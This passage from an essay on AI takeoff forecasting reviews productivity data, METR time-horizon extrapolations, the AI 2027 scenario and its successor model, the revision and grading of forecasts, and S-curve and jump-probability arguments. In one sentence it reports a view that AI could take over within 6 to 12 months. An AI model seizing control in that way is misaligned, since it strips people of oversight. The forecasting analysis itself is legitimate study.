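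The boom has also taken resources from other uses. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025, and that businesses in many places can't find construction workers. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent. Investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3 per cent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames data centres for the fall in housing investment, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right if AI spending has pushed up interest rates, as many people think, though Baker is not sure it has. Physical bottlenecks such as shortages of workers and chips would slow a much larger expansion.

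Gains from using AI are more likely to show up in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The table uses figures for American businesses outside farming from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
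| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as an annual rate | 4.9% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, enough to add about 5 per cent to output per hour. But the speed-up began about three years before ChatGPT, and it only brings growth back to its long-run average. The quarterly figure of 4.9 per cent is the highest since 2020 and could be an early sign of a larger speed-up. But quarterly figures are very noisy, and this one was first estimated at 3.6 per cent.

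The average may also conceal large gains in some parts of the economy. Productivity at non-financial corporations rose by 5 per cent over the year but fell slightly in manufacturing. Workers' share of business output dropped to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. That share would be expected to fall if AI were replacing labour, but it can fall for many other reasons.

The economy shows nothing like the acceleration seen in measures of AI progress. This is weak evidence about what AGI would do, because people still do most of the work that could hold growth back.

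Economists' forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about how much work AI will change. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. This gives a productivity gain of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade, or about 16 per cent in total. Both forecasts came before reasoning models. If AI could do half of all tasks at half the cost, Acemoglu's method would give a productivity gain of 25 per cent.

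That would still be a one-time gain, because the method counts savings on existing tasks and leaves out any feedback from AI helping to produce new ideas. Professional forecasters don't seem to expect such feedback. Jones and colleagues found that the forecasters' long-term predictions fit productivity rising by a constant amount each year, which means a slowly falling growth rate.

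## What forecasts of takeoff should assume

Every forecast of AGI assumes some curve, even one that gives only a date. The simplest method is to extend METR's time horizon until it reaches whatever task length seems enough for AGI. The table extends it from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 14 hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

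| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings that get shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 25 months | 14 months | 13 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 50 months | 29 months | 21 months |
| A century of work (200,000 hours) | 97 months | 55 months | 31 months |

The forecast date for the nearest target depends far more on the current doubling time than on whether that time shrinks. If it does shrink, the forecast date for the furthest target moves two years earlier.

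The curve in the last column reaches infinity after 40 months. It would do so even if the horizon had started at 14 seconds, because the date depends only on how long the first doubling takes and how quickly the doubling time shrinks. A forecaster who assumes such a curve therefore sets the latest possible date for AGI regardless of how capable AI is now.

### *AI 2027* and its successor

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company whose AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025. During 2027, AI takes over all of the company's coding and then becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

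One model behind the scenario extended METR's trend to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This AI would make a company as productive as if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. The model assumed that doublings of the time horizon would get shorter by themselves, and that AI would also speed up the research behind them. With central inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. Without the first assumption, the predicted date was September 2028.

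In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a replacement called the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It combines METR's trend with projections of compute and staff, and with guesses about how much AI helps researchers. In the model, AI first takes over coding. It then acquires "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it can replace all human researchers, and in the last stage it improves itself.

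With central inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old one.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| A limited supply of compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Most of this delay came from changes to the model rather than from slow progress in the world. The old model had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would help, and it left out the fact that software tends to become harder to improve. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* had also criticised it at length, and one of its builders agreed with some of the points.

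The new model still depends heavily on the assumed curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had a median date of 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Assuming that doubling times stay constant instead of shrinking moved that date to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brought it back to 2030, so the estimate of current speed mattered almost as much as the shape of the curve.

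The shape of progress matters again once AI does all the research. In the new model with median inputs, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In the old model, each took about 30 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 45 months in the new model and 17 in the old one. But the new model's inputs are very uncertain, and doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of its simulations.

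### How the dates moved in 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons. Both forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling faster, and Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

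That requirement was little more than a guess, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added other methods. Their favourite uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time left = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The formula gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, for a date of May 2028. Methods based on revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project found this agreement somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

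The forecasts changed much more after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Everyone in the group now expects an AI that can replace every human researcher to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

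This forecast depends little on further acceleration. A straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave February 2027, partly because those simulations started from better research taste. Extending researchers' own reports of their uplift gave mid-2028. The dispute over 2027 is therefore mainly about how fast progress is now and how much remains to be done.

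Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions whether AI already makes Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. If it did, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of them to losing its best models. Asked a similar question, OpenAI's researchers typically said they would give up 40 per cent of their team to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, which implies that it makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli also argues that faster AI research is no evidence that AI will soon master work in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect.

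Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and recommends plans that would work whether it arrives then or later.

### How past forecasts have done

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

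| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how one averages. The AI Futures Project averaged several categories, but the median of the individual predictions was 84 per cent. The original publication also graphed the wrong path for the time horizon, which complicates the grading. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graphed path.

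Other forecasters made similar errors about 2025. Respondents to a survey by the AI Digest expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81. Their forecast of AI companies' revenue was about half the actual figure. Cotra reviewed a separate set of forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

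Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments that a burst of progress would raise time horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, with no very large jump.

In 2026 forecasters tended instead to underestimate progress. That January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this forecast already looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Todd's estimate of 40 hours for Claude Mythos would mean that AI had reached Cotra's year-end 80th percentile by April.

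Forecasters' errors have changed direction from one year to the next, so there is no steady bias to correct for. Longer-range forecasts have held up reasonably well in some respects. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that openly available models would fall behind, as clearly wrong.

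### Wrong dates and wrong shapes

A forecast can predict the shape of AI progress correctly but get the dates wrong. It can also be accurate at first even though it predicts the wrong shape. Suppose a forecaster expects AI ability to double three times, with each doubling taking half as long as the last.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21 months |
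| Right shape, slower pace | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
| Wrong shape | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months |

A grader scoring the forecast after the first doubling would give it a perfect score if the last row were true and a lower score if the middle row were true. But the forecaster would be right about the acceleration only if the middle row were true.

The February audit of *AI 2027* had the same weakness, because most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, but only if the scenario has the right shape. AI's boost to research is a better test. The audit found this boost behind schedule in February, but by November Lifland and colleagues thought it was five months ahead. If they are right, no single pace describes both the boost and the slower progress on other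 measures, and the scenario placed the acceleration too late. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute caused much of the speed-up, the boost may be well under five months ahead, or not ahead at all.

People can also revise their dates for AGI without changing their view of whether takeoff will be continuous or sudden. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Those expectations are compatible with a continuous takeoff.

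### Whether every exponential becomes an S-curve

Skeptics often reply to AI forecasts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, agrees in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but points out that this doesn't tell anyone when the curve will bend. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Forecasters also wrongly predicted that growth in solar power would level off. When Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data in early 2026, the next model released beat their prediction.

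Alexander chose these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so the examples don't show how often such predictions fail. The record for aircraft speed did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres per hour.

The height of an S-curve's ceiling matters as well as the date of its bend. The table shows how much later an S-curve reaches a target than an exponential does if both initially double every four months.

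| Ceiling | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10 times the target | less than 3 weeks |
| Twice the target | 4 months |
| 10 per cent above the target | 14 months |
| Below the target | It never gets there |

The S-curve objection therefore matters only if the ceiling is below AGI or barely above it. People could estimate the ceiling for aircraft because engineers understood the limits of the engines. Nobody has a comparable theory of how capable AI can become.

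To predict when the bend will come, a forecaster needs to know what drives progress and what will run out. Rapid growth in compute for reinforcement learning is one candidate. If reinforcement learning makes up 1 per cent of a company's training compute, using ten times as much for it raises the total by only 9 per cent. If it makes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Kokotajlo used this argument in December 2025 to predict that progress would probably slow within a year or two. Progress sped up during the first of those years, perhaps because AI helped with research or because pretraining improved. A forecaster can't tell when the bend will come from one input if other sources of progress are growing.

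Useful evidence of a slowdown in AI progress would include slower data-centre construction or longer waits for electricity, especially if algorithms weren't improving fast enough to compensate. Progress per unit of compute would also have to fall on several kinds of test, because slower gains on one old benchmark could mean only that the test was nearly saturated.

Without a good model of the causes, Alexander uses Lindy's law. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so the trend was about seven years old when he wrote. The law gives a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two years. But the estimate depends on the choice of trend. The faster progress that came with reasoning models is only a little over two years old, so its chance of ending within two years is about 47 per cent. The law also doesn't predict whether the next change will be a slowdown or another speed-up.

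### A forecast with three parts

A forecast can keep the possibilities apart by adding them separately:

future level = current level + usual gain + effect of any rate change + any jump

The table applies this to the ECI, starting from the record of 174 in November 2026.

| Assumption | November 2028 | November 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues at 14 points a year | 202 | 230 |
| The rate doubles to 28 points a year | 230 | 286 |
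| The rate halves to 7 points a year | 188 | 202 |
| The trend continues, with one jump worth two years of progress | 230 | 258 |

A doubled rate and a single jump give the same score in 2028 but very different scores in 2030, and averaging them would hide this difference. If a forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance to the usual rate, 40 to the doubled rate and 20 to the halved rate, the average for 2028 would be 210, which none of the three rates produces. Adding a 4 per cent chance of the jump raises the average by only about one point, although the jump would add 28 if it happened.

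The chance of at least one jump over several years is

1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years

At AI Impacts' historical average of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over five years is about 0.5 per cent. If the yearly chance for AI were 20 times higher, the five-year chance would be about 10 per cent.

The historical rate of jumps might be too high for AI, because AI Impacts picked trends that were likely to contain them, and because competition between AI companies may leave fewer large steps to take.

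But the estimate might also be too low, because it is based on jumps per year, and AI companies probably do far more research in a year than shipbuilders did in a decade. If jumps depend on the amount of research, they should come more often in AI, and more often still as AI does more of the research. The trends are also weak evidence about an unfamiliar method of the kind Byrnes expects.

The historical rate also counts only jumps worth at least a century of progress. For a quantity that doubles every four months, a century is 300 doublings, or a factor of about 10⁹⁰, so no plausible invention would qualify. A two-year jump wouldn't count either, but it could surprise safety researchers and governments. Forecasters should choose the size of jump that matters for their purpose and admit that nobody has a good historical rate for it.

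### Making a forecast testable

A forecast should name its metric, including the kind of task and the required success rate, because a claim such as "AI will have a time horizon of a year" could be true under one metric and false under another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts time horizons of years to decades at 50 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. For the same kind of task at 90 per cent reliability, it predicts something more like hours or days.

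A forecast should also distinguish public models from those inside companies. The AI Futures Project now estimates separately how much each speeds up research. A forecast about internal models may look wrong for months if people test it against public releases. The group has also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a date missed because a government delayed a system would not count against the forecast.

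Researchers should test competing curves on data they didn't use to fit them, as Epoch AI did for the ECI. Forecasts that include feedback should also state what limits that feedback. The August version of the AI Futures Model added the time needed to train a new system before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, for the same reason that Ord's minimum generation time does. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, also gave a 25 per cent chance that unknown delays would make even the fastest takeoff last at least six months.

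Finally, forecasters should say in advance what would change their minds. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. Another test is the ECI record, which by May 2027 should be about 175 if AI returns to its old trend, 181 if it keeps its current lead and improves at the usual rate, and 188 if it improves twice as fast. Scores for recent models are uncertain by about three points, so one result could distinguish 175 from 188, but probably not either from 181.

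No such result could establish that a singularity is coming. If one doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4, and each later doubling also takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, the curve will reach infinity 16 months after the second doubling. But if the second doubling took 4.5 months, the wait is more than 40 months. If it took 5, the curve is an ordinary exponential and never reaches infinity. Time horizons are already uncertain by much more than this. Kokotajlo worries that METR may have largely stopped measuring them by 2027 because long tasks are expensive to create, which would make it even harder to tell explosive growth from a steady exponential.
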